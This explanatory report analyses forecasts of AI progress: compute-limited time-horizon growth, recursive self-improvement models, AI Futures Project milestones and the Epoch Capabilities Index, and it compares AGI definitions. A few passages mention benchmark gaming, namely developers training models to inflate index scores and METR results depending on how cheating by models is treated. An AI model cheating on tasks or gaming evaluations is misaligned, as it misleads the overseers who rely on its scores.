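Doublings may also depend on how fast companies can add computing power. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, assumed that a model's horizon depends on its effective compute, and that better algorithms come from experiments, which need compute too. Both the horizon and OpenAI's research compute had grown at roughly constant exponential rates. From this they derived that

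future horizon growth = past horizon growth × (future compute growth / past compute growth)

If the horizon has been doubling every seven months and the growth rate of compute falls by half, the horizon then doubles every 14 months.

They checked one part of this on two families of open models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Each family includes models of several sizes trained with the same algorithms, so the differences come mainly from compute. Horizon rose with compute in nearly a straight line on logarithmic axes, and a single slope accounted for 91% of the variation within the families. The slope was about 0.45, so doubling the horizon took about 4.6 times as much compute. At that rate, the seven doublings from 16 to 2,000 hours would take about 44,000 times as much effective compute.

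So each doubling is equally hard if difficulty is measured by the factor by which compute must grow, but it takes several times as much compute as the last. Better algorithms supply part of the increase, and the price of computing falls, but someone still has to pay for the rest.

Whitfill and colleagues then applied OpenAI's spending projections, in which the growth of compute slows after about 2028. This moved the projected date for a one-month horizon at 50% success from 2029 to 2033. At 80% success, the projected date was seven years later than on the simple trend. The largest models in the two families also fell slightly below the straight line, which would mean that each doubling takes a larger multiple of compute than the last. Allowing for that increased the projected delay for a one-week horizon from two years to seven.

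Some of those dates already look too late. If the secondhand report that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks about a working week long is right, AI reached that point years earlier than the slower forecasts predicted. The link between compute and horizons could still hold, since compute and algorithms may have improved faster than expected. But the formula treats compute as the only limit on research, so it can't capture any acceleration from AI doing the research itself. Adding human researchers to the formula changes little, since halving the growth of compute then cuts horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%.

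### The faster pace since 2024

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that the length of tasks AI models can complete has doubled every 196 days since 2019, and every 89 days since 2024. Doublings may have sped up because each was easier than the last, but companies also changed how they train models at about that time, which could explain the speedup too.

From 2024, AI companies greatly expanded reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. They had been using so little of it that they could expand it at little cost. Ord estimated in October 2025 that companies had scaled it up about a millionfold while at most doubling the total cost of training, and that another millionfold increase would multiply the total cost by a million. *METR Time Horizons* accordingly forecast that progress would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027,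 once reinforcement learning made up a sizable share of compute spending.

Kokotajlo leans toward this explanation, although the alternative would support his own theory. He points out that progress also sped up on other benchmarks, including some whose trends nobody expects to bend upward. He still thinks it plausible, but not likely, that the faster pace is the start of task length's climb to infinity.

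Shorter delays between training and release may account for a little more of the change. GPT-4 reportedly came out seven months after OpenAI finished its main training run, while xAI's Grok 3 took only about a month. If the delay shrank by six months between two models released 24 months apart, their training runs finished 30 months apart. Six doublings between those models would appear to take four months each when they actually took five. As titotal noted, though, developers probably improved GPT-4 during the delay, so only part of it should count.

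Doublings haven't clearly slowed down yet, or clearly sped up. The latest reported doubling time, from November 2026, is about 3.6 months, or 110 days. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.6, the horizon doubled every 97 days. If each doubling after that had taken 10% less time than the last, four more would have brought the doubling time down to about 64 days. The new figure is secondhand and comes from a different set of tasks, so a smaller speedup is still possible.

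Larger inputs therefore seem to explain the faster pace better than easier doublings do. To test whether doublings are getting easier, one would have to plot horizons against all the effective compute that went into each model, including reinforcement learning, and see whether each doubling took a smaller multiple of compute than the last. The closest available comparison is within the Llama and Qwen families, where the line is almost straight and, if anything, bends toward harder doublings.

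## From automated coding to superintelligence

The length of tasks AI can complete seems to have grown faster since 2024 because companies put more resources into training, while people still directed the research. If AI systems took over that research, each improvement would also make them better researchers, so the next improvement might come sooner. The AI Futures Project designed its milestones to track this process, from AI that takes over the programming at a leading AI company to superintelligence.

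### Five milestones

| Milestone | What the system can do | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Automated coder | replace the company's whole programming staff | if the company dropped its human programmers today, it would work as fast as it would with them and no AI |
| Superhuman AI researcher | make human AI researchers unnecessary | it also matches a research staff made up entirely of people as good as the best one |
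| Superintelligent AI researcher | far outdo the best AI researcher | its lead over the company's best researcher is twice the best researcher's lead over the median one |
| Top-human-expert-dominating AI | match the top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | given three months and a large technology company's resources, it could automate 95% of remote jobs in the US |
| Superintelligence | far outdo the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks | it could do those jobs with a lead over the best human twice the best human's lead over the median professional |

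Research taste separates the superhuman researcher from the automated coder. It is the skill of choosing research directions and experiments and learning from the results. A good programmer can get an experiment running quickly, but needs research taste to judge whether the experiment is worthwhile.

The research milestones limit how much of the company's computing power a system may use. The limit is 5% for the automated coder and 1% for the superhuman researcher's work on choosing and interpreting experiments. Without these limits, a company could claim a milestone for a system that needed all its chips and left none for experiments.

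The first three milestones concern only AI research, while the last two cover nearly all cognitive work, so a system could become a superintelligent AI researcher and still be a mediocre lawyer. The forecasters estimate dates for the last two by converting research ability into general ability, and they admit that the conversion is very rough.

### Twice the gap

Two of the milestones, the superintelligent researcher and superintelligence, depend on multiples of the gaps between people. The forecasters measure those gaps in standard deviations on an assumed bell curve. In a company with a thousand researchers, the best would typically be about 3.2 standard deviations above the median. A superintelligent researcher would have to be twice that distance above the best, another 6.4 standard deviations, which is 9.6 above the median.

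Fewer than one researcher in 10²¹ would be that good. No real population could supply such a person for comparison, so the forecasters imagine drawing researchers from an unlimited number of parallel Earths. This makes the definition precise, but it assumes the bell curve continues far beyond any skill anyone has measured.

As on Google DeepMind's scale, the choice of unit matters. The second gap is twice the first in standard deviations, but if each standard deviation doubled a researcher's useful output, it would be more than 90 times the first in output.

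The threshold for a superintelligent researcher also depends on the size of the company. The best of a hundred researchers would be only about 2.5 standard deviations above the median, which would put the superintelligent researcher 7.5 above it. For superintelligence, the forecasters avoid this problem by using one large comparison group for every job. They define the median professional as the median of everyone who took the SAT, the American college entrance exam, if all of them had trained for that job.

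On this measure, the step from the best researcher to the superintelligent one is twice as long as the step from the median researcher to the best, so a system improving at a constant rate would take twice as long to cross it. If AI crossed it faster than the earlier step, the placement of the threshold could not explain the speedup, though threshold placement could explain some of the apparent accelerations on other scales.

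### Better researchers and harder problems

The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that "an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines", and concluded that an intelligence explosion would unquestionably follow. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) object in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that it might not, because the next design could be so much harder that even a better designer would take longer to find it.

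In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers identified the premise that Good's argument needs, which he called the proportionality thesis. It holds that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Suppose people build a system 10% more capable than themselves. If that system can build one 10% more capable again, and so on, capability grows without limit. If each gain is instead half the last (10%, then 5%, then 2.5%), capability never rises more than about 21% above the human level.

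In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom defined a system's rate of improvement as the effort that goes into improving it ("optimization power") divided by its resistance to improvement ("recalcitrance"). He was unsure how long AI would take to go from human level to superintelligence but thought days or weeks were plausible.

A simple growth model shows what the ratio has to do for successive steps to get easier. Let A be the level of AI software, measured by how much research work a fixed stock of computers can do with it. If AI does the research, better software supplies more research effort, and effort contributes A^λ to the growth rate. But improvements also get harder to find, which divides the growth rate by A^β. The growth rate is then

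g = kA^(λ − β)

where k is a constant. Each time A doubles, the growth rate is multiplied by 2^(λ − β), so the time for the next doubling is multiplied by 2^(β − λ). With r = λ/β, doublings get shorter if r is above 1 and longer if r is below 1. Chalmers's thesis corresponds to λ = 1, in which case the outcome depends on whether β is less than 1.

The table shows how long ten doublings would take if the first took four months.

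| r | β | Next doubling compared with the last | Ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1 | 0.87 times as long | 23 months |
| 1.2 | 0.25 | 0.97 times as long | 34 months |
| 1 | any | the same | 40 months |
| 0.8 | 0.25 | 1.04 times as long | 47 months |
| 0.8 | 1 | 1.15 times as long | 81 months |

Even if r is above 1, doublings get easier very slowly when β is small, so the first ten look almost like steady exponential growth.

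The formula also assumes that better software speeds up research immediately. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) adds a delay between an improvement in AI and the faster research that results. A company has to train, evaluate and deploy a new model before its research agents can work any better, and some of the gain may be lost in the process. If agents propose ten times as many ideas but the company can test only twice as many, research speeds up at most twofold.

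### Forethought's estimate

Davidson and Houlden (2025) try to quantify this model in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, published by the research organization Forethought. They begin with an AI that replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable copies, each thinking 30 times as fast, which gives the company 900 times as much research labor. They then hold the company's computing power constant, so all further progress comes from software.

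First they estimated how much such an AI would speed up software progress on the day the company deployed it.

| Method | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| ask five AI researchers for the overall effect | 10 times |
| ask the same five about each source of speed-up separately | 28 times |
| ask researchers how much having less compute would slow each of them down | 21 times |
| apply a simple economic formula | 15 times |

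In the economic formula, 900 times the labor speeds up progress only about 15 times, because copies working in parallel duplicate each other's work and compete for the same chips to run experiments. Having 30 times as many researchers speeds up progress 2.8 times, and having them think 30 times as fast multiplies that by 5.5.

Davidson and Houlden chose a range of 2 to 32, with a median of 8. They went lower than most of the methods' estimates because weaker AI systems would already have found some of the easy improvements by then. This correction is sensible, but its size is a guess. Two of the four figures also come from the same five people.

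Their second question was whether progress would then keep accelerating, which depends on r. They started from a study of image-recognition software, in which training efficiency doubled 1.4 times each time the number of researchers doubled. They then adjusted that figure five times.

| Evidence or adjustment | r |
|---|---|
| efficiency gains in image recognition | 1.4 |
| more efficient training also produces more capable models | 2.8 |
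| further gains come after the main training run | 4 |
| computing power for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| there are no new, larger computers with easy gains to find | 1.7 |
| returns get worse before such an AI arrives | 1.2 |

The final value of r is close to 1, and each adjustment changes it by more than its distance from 1. The first adjustment multiplies r by 2, a compromise between about 1.7 from small machine-learning experiments and about 2.5 from studies of human productivity, with Davidson and Houlden giving the experiments more weight. If they had used only the experiments, r would have been about 1.02, and each doubling would have been almost exactly as hard as the last.

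To account for this uncertainty, they sampled r uniformly on a logarithmic scale from 0.4 to 3.6. About 58% of the range on that scale lies above 1, which gives their estimate of a roughly 60% chance of acceleration. The estimate therefore reflects the bounds they chose more than a separate finding.

Software can't improve forever, so the model also has a ceiling. The pair estimated that software could become between a million and 10 quadrillion times more efficient before reaching it. They compared AI training with the computation a human brain does in its first 30 years, then asked how much better than a brain a learning system could be. They describe this part as largely guesswork. As software approaches the ceiling, the model lowers r by the same amount at each doubling.

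At the central values, the feedback is weak. Software had been doubling every three months by their measure, so with an eightfold speed-up the first doubling takes about 11 days. Each doubling then takes slightly less time than the last until r falls below 1, after about eight doublings, when one takes about 10 days. Doublings then slow down, and the sixteenth takes as long as the first. Nearly all the speed comes from replacing people with a vastly larger AI workforce, rather than from each step making the next one easier.

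Progress accelerates much more with other draws from the range. Across all its simulations, the model gives about a 60% chance that three years of AI progress at recent rates would fit into one year, and about a 20% chance that ten years would. Allowing time to retrain each new generation changes these figures by only a percentage point or two, because the company can use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training runs.

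The model's forecast of rapid progress depends on the assumption that extra labor can make up for a shortage of computing power at a fixed rate, however large the labor force gets. If a million AI researchers were all waiting for the same experiments to finish, a million better ones might achieve hardly anything more. The forecast would then be wrong from the start, whatever the value of r.

### From coder to superintelligence in a year

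The AI Futures Project asks whether, after AI has taken over all the research, improvements in its research taste alone would make each doubling of its effect on research speed take less time than the last. The question assumes no extra computing power and no better programming.

In the median case, each doubling would take 20% longer than the last, because ideas would get harder to find faster than taste improved. The doublings get shorter in 38% of the simulations. In the rest, any acceleration would also require more computing power or better programming.

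This is a large change from the model behind *AI 2027*, in which each doubling took roughly 0.7 times as long as the one before. Most of the difference comes from a lower estimate of how quickly AI acquires taste. The forecasters based the new estimate on how fast AI has crossed the range of human ability on various measures. That took from three years in image recognition to about half a century in chess, so it is not surprising that the new model's outcomes range from a takeoff of a few months to one that fizzles out.

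The group also corrected an error in its older model, in which AI that permanently doubled the speed of research would make software improve twice as fast forever. If each improvement takes more research than the last, faster research uses up the easy improvements sooner, and part of the speedup fades. This correction, together with lower estimates of how much early AI systems speed up research, moved the forecast for advanced coding AI about two years later.

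Lifland gives odds for the whole distance from an automated coder to superintelligence.

| Time taken | Model with Lifland's settings | Lifland's overall view |
|---|---|---|
| under 1 year | 26% | 30% |
| under 3 years | 43% | 60% |

He raised the odds because the model leaves out AI's effect on chip design, chip manufacturing and the wider economy. Growth in these areas could bring superintelligence within three years even if better taste alone did not. A company with almost unlimited AI labor might also turn to research that needs fewer experiments. Kokotajlo also raised his odds, though he trusts the model less for this period than for the years before an automated coder.

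Even on Lifland's more optimistic figures, the transition has a 40% chance of taking more than three years. Legg expects a similar gap of three to six years between minimal and full AGI, though that is a different step. A short transition could also result from having far more chips by then, rather than from easier steps.

### Measuring the loop

These forecasts rest heavily on judgment. But companies have begun to use AI in their own research, so parts of the feedback loop should already be measurable. Cunningham and colleagues call the acceleration self-sustaining if AI progress would keep speeding up even if the number of human researchers, computing power and all other outside inputs did not grow. They estimate whether today's systems meet that condition.

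They measure capability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one fitted score. In recent data, doubling a model's effective compute adds about 4.5 points, and they assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency does the same. They also estimate that algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both been tripling each year, so doubling research inputs eventually doubles efficiency.

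The loop sustains itself if those 4.5 points at least double the research effort again, which is about 15% more research effort for each point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so switching from Opus 4.7 to 4.8 would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

The actual gain appears to be smaller. The index rose 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, and Opus 4.8. Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them about four times as productive, and Cunningham and colleagues assume it had no effect on productivity at the start of the period. A fourfold gain spread over 16 points is 9% per point. To reach the threshold, Claude would have had to make the engineers roughly ten times as productive.

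The self-reported figure is probably too high. METR's survey of technical workers found gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and even a twofold gain would be only about 4% per point. Faster engineers also don't speed up research by the same factor, since experiments account for much of the cost of research. Both points support the conclusion that the loops are "not currently strong enough" to sustain an acceleration.

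But the average could hide a recent change. If productivity doubled over the first 12 points and doubled again over the last four, each of the last four points would have raised it by about 19%, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues agree that the return is probably rising, because going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped research far more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

The threshold is also uncertain, so the calculation is more useful for showing which numbers matter than for settling the question. It relies on a 2024 estimate that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, but a newer estimate that covers the whole development process is ten times. Changing only that number lowers the threshold to about 7%, and the 9% gain would then be enough. But research inputs may also have grown faster lately. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing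 used for AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. Faster growth in inputs would mean that each unit of research achieved less, which would raise the threshold again.

Genewein and colleagues explain why small errors can change such estimates so much. AI may be increasing research output exponentially while the research needed for each advance also grows exponentially, so the pace of progress depends on a small difference between two uncertain rates. Suppose AI raises research output by 40% a year. If the research needed for each advance grows by 35% a year, progress is 44% faster after ten years, but if it grows by 45%, progress is 30% slower.

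### What the companies report

AI can take over a larger share of research without a comparable change in pace. By Anthropic's own ratings, Claude led under 1% of the company's AI research work in February 2026 and 26% in August, yet the company found no sustained doubling in the pace of AI development.

Both findings can be true. If AI completed 26% of the work instantly and the other 74% took as long as before, the work as a whole would go about 35% faster. AI would have to remove half of the total time to double the pace of research, and 90% to make it ten times as fast. Automating the last tasks therefore speeds up research far more than automating the first ones, so the late stages could feel sudden even if AI took over tasks at a constant rate.

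OpenAI's September claim to have reached an "automated research intern", able to do research tasks of a few days, is consistent with this. People still direct the intern's work, and the success rates OpenAI published for October suggest that it is far from reliable, as does Naam's reading of them. A system that fails often can save a lot of time if its mistakes are easy to spot, but a company would still need someone to supervise it.

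One comparison also gives some evidence about taste, the ability that separates an automated coder from a superhuman researcher. Cunningham and colleagues report that Anthropic had Claude and human researchers make the same decisions about AI research. Claude models from 2025 did better half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did better 64% of the time in April 2026. If those decisions are typical, AI already has better taste than an ordinary researcher at the company. But doing better 64% of the time in one comparison is far from matching the best researcher at everything, and it takes months to learn whether many of the most valuable decisions were right.

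The same models do well on problems with a clear target, such as making a program run faster, where they generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours. But they seldom succeed at complex debugging. A company could therefore get a lot of automated research on some parts of AI development and very little on others.

Cunningham and colleagues expect this to cause growth spurts. Suppose training a model takes two processes that each cost $50 million. If AI makes one of them ten times cheaper, the total falls from $100 million to $55 million. Making the same process ten times cheaper again lowers the total only to $50.5 million. Progress would then nearly stop until AI could also help with the second process, though someone who watched the first improvement might have expected an explosion.

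Forecasters disagree about how soon the loop will get stronger. In a METR study in August 2025, the median expert gave a 20% chance that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029, and the median superforecaster, someone with an outstanding forecasting record, gave 8%. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that an AI system could build its own successor by the end of 2028. Clark was forecasting a different event, and his forecast could be consistent with the study's if AI became able to do all the research but limited computing power still held back progress.

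### From AI research to everything else

An AI that became superhuman at AI research might not become superhuman at anything else, because the feedback loop needs only the abilities that improve algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues think the first acceleration is more likely to be narrow, covering programming, mathematics and other work that a computer can check quickly. Progress might stay slow in fields where data is scarce or results take years to judge.

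A narrow system could still find something that improves AI in every field, such as a way for models to keep learning after release. The step from superintelligent researcher to superintelligence might then be short. Without such a method, the AI would have to gain its remaining abilities one by one, and some would depend on physical experiments that take just as long however good the scientist is.

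Genewein and colleagues describe four routes from AGI to superintelligence, which developers could follow at the same time:

- **Scaling:** using more computing power, larger models and more data
- **New paradigms:** replacing today's methods with very different designs or ways of training
- **Collectives:** having many AGI systems divide up work, as a company or a market does
- **Self-improvement:** having AI improve its own code, training data or division of labor

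Each route has its own obstacles. Developers who rely on scaling may run out of high-quality text later this decade, though AI might generate its own training data through simulations and experience. Nobody can predict when a new paradigm will arrive. Collectives spend more of their effort on coordination as they grow. Self-improvement may stall if developers can't find good enough ways to judge the results, because an AI that can't tell a better successor from a worse one will eventually choose a worse one. Even a very fast AI researcher has to wait for large experiments to finish and for factories to make better chips.

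How serious these obstacles are depends partly on what counts as superintelligence. Genewein and colleagues require a system to reliably beat tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years with 2010 technology, and to do so in perhaps a tenth of the time. Since they count a collective of AI systems as one system, millions of fast copies of a human-level AI might qualify, even if no copy is smarter than a person.

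If so, the last step could depend mostly on cost. On their conservative estimate, the computing cost of running a given AI falls fourfold each year. A company that could afford to run a thousand copies in one year could run about four million for the same money six years later. This would require no new discoveries about intelligence itself, but the company would have to work out how to organize four million copies.

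The same four million copies would meet the AI Futures Project's definition only if their combined work were of much higher quality than the best human's. A thousand competent mathematicians can't necessarily do the work of one great one, and a problem that takes a single deep insight may not divide into parts. A company with an AGI might reach superintelligence under the other definition by buying more chips, but reaching it under the AI Futures Project's might still require abilities that no existing system has.

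## The same models placed on different scales

Different scales give different grades to existing models as well as to superintelligence, and placing the same few models on several scales shows how large the differences are. The Epoch Capabilities Index is a good place to start because it scores models released years apart on a single scale.

### One score from many tests

Few benchmarks last long enough to compare GPT-4 with a model from 2026. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years. Its index addresses this by linking benchmarks through models that were tested on more than one of them. Suppose GPT-4 and o1 were both tested on benchmark A, and o1 and GPT-6 Astra were both tested on benchmark B. If o1 scored 90% on A and 40% on B, then B is harder. The gap between o1's two scores helps place GPT-4 and Astra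 on the same scale, though they were never tested on the same benchmark. The index links 41 benchmarks this way, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*.

The method has to estimate capability and difficulty together because each depends on the other. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains that a model counts as more capable if it scores well on difficult benchmarks, and a benchmark counts as more difficult if capable models score badly on it. A computer can search for the capabilities and difficulties that best fit all the results at once. The fit uses the S-shaped curve from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, so a model should score 50% on a benchmark whose difficulty equals the model's capability.

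Each benchmark also has its own slope, which is how steeply scores rise as models improve. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the same difficulty, 145.4, to WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, and the ARC-AGI puzzles. But a model that improved from 140 to 150 on the index would go from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI therefore separates models near its difficulty more sharply than WeirdML does, but over a narrower range.

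The fit uses only benchmark results, not release dates or computing power, so the method doesn't force the index to rise steadily over the years.

### What a point is worth

*AI capabilities progress has sped up*, an analysis by the same organization, gives GPT-4 a score of 125.8. GPT-5 scored 150, and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026.

Epoch AI sets the scale by convention, fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and every other score gives a model's position relative to those two. GPT-4 is about 4 points below Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Astra is 17 points above GPT-5. For comparison, Epoch AI notes that the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 is about 8 points.

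According to Epoch AI, a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. The curve makes this true in one sense, because a ten-point rise anywhere on the scale multiplies a model's odds of success on a given benchmark by the same factor. That factor is about eight on ARC-AGI and a little more than two on WeirdML.

The benchmark results can't confirm that the index spaces models correctly. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* correctly argues that no true interval scale of AI capability exists, and compares the index to IQ. If every ten index points instead doubled a model's score, and the curve were adjusted to match, every predicted test result would stay the same. But if GPT-4 scored 1, GPT-5 would score 5.4 and Astra about 17, so the step from GPT-5 to Astra would be nearly three times as large as the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5.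 On the published index, it is about 30% smaller. The usual spacing gives a simpler curve, which is a reason to use it but not evidence that capability itself comes in those units.

A single score also doesn't show how a model's ability varies by field. A model with a general score of 155 can perform on mathematics tests like a typical model with a score of 160, and a highly specialized model may get a low general score however good it is in its own field.

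### A bend in 2024 and a steady climb since

*AI capabilities progress has sped up*, which used data up to December 2025, found that the best index score had risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, about 90% faster than before. A later estimate, with data up to September 2026, put the pace since September 2024 at 14 points a year. From GPT-5 to Astra, the pace was about 16 points a year.

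The index shows one speed-up, around 2024, and then a roughly constant pace. The exact date is less certain than the speed-up itself because, as Epoch AI acknowledges, its published method for detecting accelerations considers only a single turning point, while a real acceleration might be more gradual.

### Few models appear on every scale

| Model | Date | Index | 50% time horizon | AGI score | Published level |
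|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 | 3.5 minutes | 27% | Emerging (Google DeepMind, for ChatGPT) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | 214 minutes | 57% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | – | about 12 hours | – | – |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | tested March 2026 | – | at least 16 hours | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 | about a working week | – | Critical in cybersecurity (OpenAI) |

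A dash marks a missing figure. Astra's time horizon is secondhand and comes from METR's newer task suite, so it isn't strictly comparable with the others.

From GPT-4 to GPT-5, the index rose by 24 points, the time horizon doubled about 5.9 times, and the AGI score, which adds up scores on ten human cognitive abilities, rose by 30 percentage points. On average, each doubling of the time horizon corresponded to a rise of about 4 points in the index and 5 percentage points in the AGI score.

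These exchange rates give only a rough way to estimate missing results. When the index launched, Epoch AI estimated that the horizon doubled with roughly every 5 index points. At that rate, Astra's 17-point lead over GPT-5 would mean 3.4 doublings, from GPT-5's 214 minutes to about 38 hours. That is close to the reported working week, but the report is too vague for the match to be much evidence that the estimate is right.

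The AGI score is harder to extrapolate because much of the gain from GPT-4 to GPT-5 came from adding sight and hearing, which a model can do only once. If the score kept rising at the average rate between those two models, Astra would score about 78%, but someone would have to test Astra to find its actual score.

### The same models at three speeds

Only GPT-4 and GPT-5 have a figure on all three numerical scales. With two models, we can calculate only an average speed of improvement, not whether it is accelerating. The agreement between the scales also isn't strong evidence that they measure the same thing, because any three measures that improve over time would put GPT-5 above GPT-4.

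Astra adds a third point for the index and, more loosely, for the time horizon. The index rose by about 10 points a year from GPT-4 to GPT-5 and by 16 a year from GPT-5 to Astra. The horizon doubled every 4.9 months over the first period and every 3.7 months over the second. Both scales show faster progress in the second period, but the first includes the slow stretch before progress sped up in 2024. Most of the difference probably comes from that speed-up rather than a new one.

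Measured in plain hours, the horizon grew by 3.5 in the 29 months between GPT-4 and GPT-5 and by about 36 in the next 13 months, more than 20 times as fast. Google DeepMind's overall rating seems not to have changed since 2023. Depending on the scale, someone could look at nearly the same models and report that progress had stopped, sped up by about half, or sped up twentyfold.

None of the columns includes the money or computing power that went into each model. The index and the horizon both show a speed-up, but that doesn't mean the later step took less money or computing power.

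### Marks for the definitions

Aguilera Briones compares definitions of AGI in a different way, by asking how well each could settle a public dispute over whether AGI has arrived. The paper gives low, partial or high marks on five criteria:

- **Testable:** competent people could run a test and agree on the result
- **Broad:** the definition requires ability across many areas, and nobody can choose those areas after seeing a system's results
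- **Clear on autonomy:** it specifies whether a system must act on its own
- **Clear standard:** it specifies whom or what the system has to match
- **Stable:** results from different years remain comparable

| Definition | Testable | Broad | Clear on autonomy | Clear standard | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beats people at most cognitive tasks | partial | low | low | low | low |
| OpenAI's charter (economically valuable work) | partial | partial | partial | partial | partial |
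| Google DeepMind's levels | partial | high | high | partial | partial |
| AGI score | high | high | partial | high | partial |
| ARC-AGI (learning new skills efficiently) | high | high | partial | high | partial |

Google DeepMind's levels rate well on autonomy because they grade it separately, but they only partly meet the testing criterion because they still lack a benchmark. The AGI score rates highly for using standardized human tests and naming a well-educated adult as the standard. It rates lower on stability because whoever adapts the tests to machines can still change the weights and conditions. ARC-AGI also rates lower on stability because its second version was so much harder that scores on the two versions aren't comparable.

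The definition that most easily supports a claim that AGI has arrived has the worst marks, but Aguilera Briones assembled it from common phrases, and no company or researcher had proposed it in those words. A company that named its tasks and comparison group in advance would get better marks.

The paper doesn't score time horizons or the index. By its criteria, both would probably score well on testability, but time horizons would score poorly on breadth because most of their tasks are in software. A bigger problem is that neither measure has a threshold for AGI, so neither could settle the dispute. They are better suited to forecasting, and Aguilera Briones accepts that a forecaster would weigh the criteria differently.

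### How well they work as benchmarks

Two raters are most likely to agree when a fixed calculation determines most of the grade. Anyone can rerun the index with Epoch AI's public code and the same test results. METR's calculation is fixed too, but the result can depend heavily on how its reviewers treat cheating. Graders of the AGI score choose their own tests. Anyone who applies Google DeepMind's levels has to choose the tasks and the pass mark, and OpenAI's five stages have no tests.

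A single definition can also decide a rating. Presgraves had built a companion program, and in July 2026 he raised its mark for setting its own goals while idle from 3 to 4 out of 5. The higher mark depends on treating the program's internal clock as part of how it runs, not as a schedule it follows. He noted that a rater who rejected this distinction would give a lower mark.

Scales also differ in how well they still separate the best systems. Google DeepMind's overall rating doesn't separate them, and METR had to write longer tasks before it could measure the models of late 2026. Epoch AI's index has no maximum, but it needs a steady supply of harder tests because it includes a model only if at least four of the model's results are between 10% and 90%. A system that scored above 90% on all but three of its tests would have no index score until someone gave it harder ones.

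Developers can train models to score well on the index, and Epoch AI concedes that the index overestimates some models for this reason. Some evidence suggests that the makers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, do this more aggressively. Developers may also publish only their flattering results, so Epoch AI runs some tests itself and collects other results from independent leaderboards. Inflating one result has little effect on the score of a model with dozens of results, but a much larger effect if the model has only four. The AGI score is harder to train for because it has no fixed set of questions. A company can't train for OpenAI's stages, but it can announce that it has reached one.

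None of the general scores seems to be a good guide to what a system will do at work. OpenAI's agents do much worse on the company's own research tasks than measured time horizons suggest. The index is further removed from work, since its points translate into expected test scores, not jobs. OpenAI's charter avoids the problem by defining AGI in terms of economically valuable work. Aguilera Briones objects that economic value isn't a cognitive ability, because a cheap system can replace a worker without matching the worker's mind. For risk, OpenAI's High and Critical thresholds are more informative than any general score, because they describe the harm a model could help cause.

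### Who can move the line

Most scales belong to the people who wrote them. Epoch AI has full rights over its index, although Google DeepMind funded the underlying paper and some DeepMind researchers worked on it. Epoch may later change the two anchor values, and each new fit can shift older scores slightly. o1 scored 142.3 in one edition and 142.7 in a later one. Outsiders can check these shifts using public code.

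Outsiders have less information with which to judge the companies' safety thresholds. As Aguilera Briones describes the policies, OpenAI's leadership makes the final decisions on advice from an internal safety group and publishes its reasons for changes. Anthropic keeps a public record of revisions and hopes for independent review, but it certifies its own results. Aguilera Briones records such facts separately from the marks, since a definition isn't false just because its author profits from it.

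OpenAI's contract with Microsoft originally let OpenAI alone decide when AGI had arrived. In October 2025 the companies agreed that an independent panel would verify any AGI claim. In April 2026 they agreed that the remaining payments would no longer depend on technological milestones. They didn't explain why, so the change doesn't prove that the threshold was unworkable. But the two companies could renegotiate the threshold when it stopped suiting them, whereas a government that had written it into law would have had no say in the new terms.

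### Numbers as gates

Exact numbers might leave less room for argument. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (Chojecki, 2025) proposes a numerical scale, named after one that ranks civilizations by how much energy they can extract. Chojecki's scale runs from fixed scripts at level 0 to full AGI at level 4 and superintelligence at level 5. Ten abilities, including planning, memory and self-revision, each get a score from 0 to 1.

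To reach level 2, "self-improving AI", a system must keep improving for at least seven days in a row in at least one field. It must also keep at least 80% of its starting score for a week, without human repairs, while the websites and software it uses change.

To reach level 3, "baby AGI", a system must improve at a set minimum rate in several fields, score at least 0.7 for planning and 0.5 for coordination, and remember a project for at least 30 days. It must also find and install a new kind of tool that improves its results, and the improvement must disappear when testers disable the tool.

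A system can clearly fail these gates, which is an advantage over OpenAI's criterion, "systems that can take actions". An agent fails if an engineer has to repair it on day five. Disabling the tool is a particularly good test because it rules out an agent that installed something useless and improved for another reason. Two raters with the same tasks and settings would probably reach the same verdict.

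The numbers are arbitrary. The scale includes no justification for why the trial should last seven days instead of 30, or why 80% is enough, and Chojecki calls the thresholds defaults that particular fields may tighten. A score of 0.7 for planning also depends on a target that someone has to choose. An agent whose plans average 14 steps scores 0.7 and passes if the target is 20, but scores 0.56 and fails if the target is 25. The minimum rate of improvement has no published value.

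No one has placed a real system on the paper's scale either. The paper leaves the benchmark for future work and illustrates the scale with invented results. Those results contain a mistake. The overall index is a weighted geometric mean, so a zero for any ability should make the total zero, but one invented agent scores zero for self-revision and 0.40 overall.

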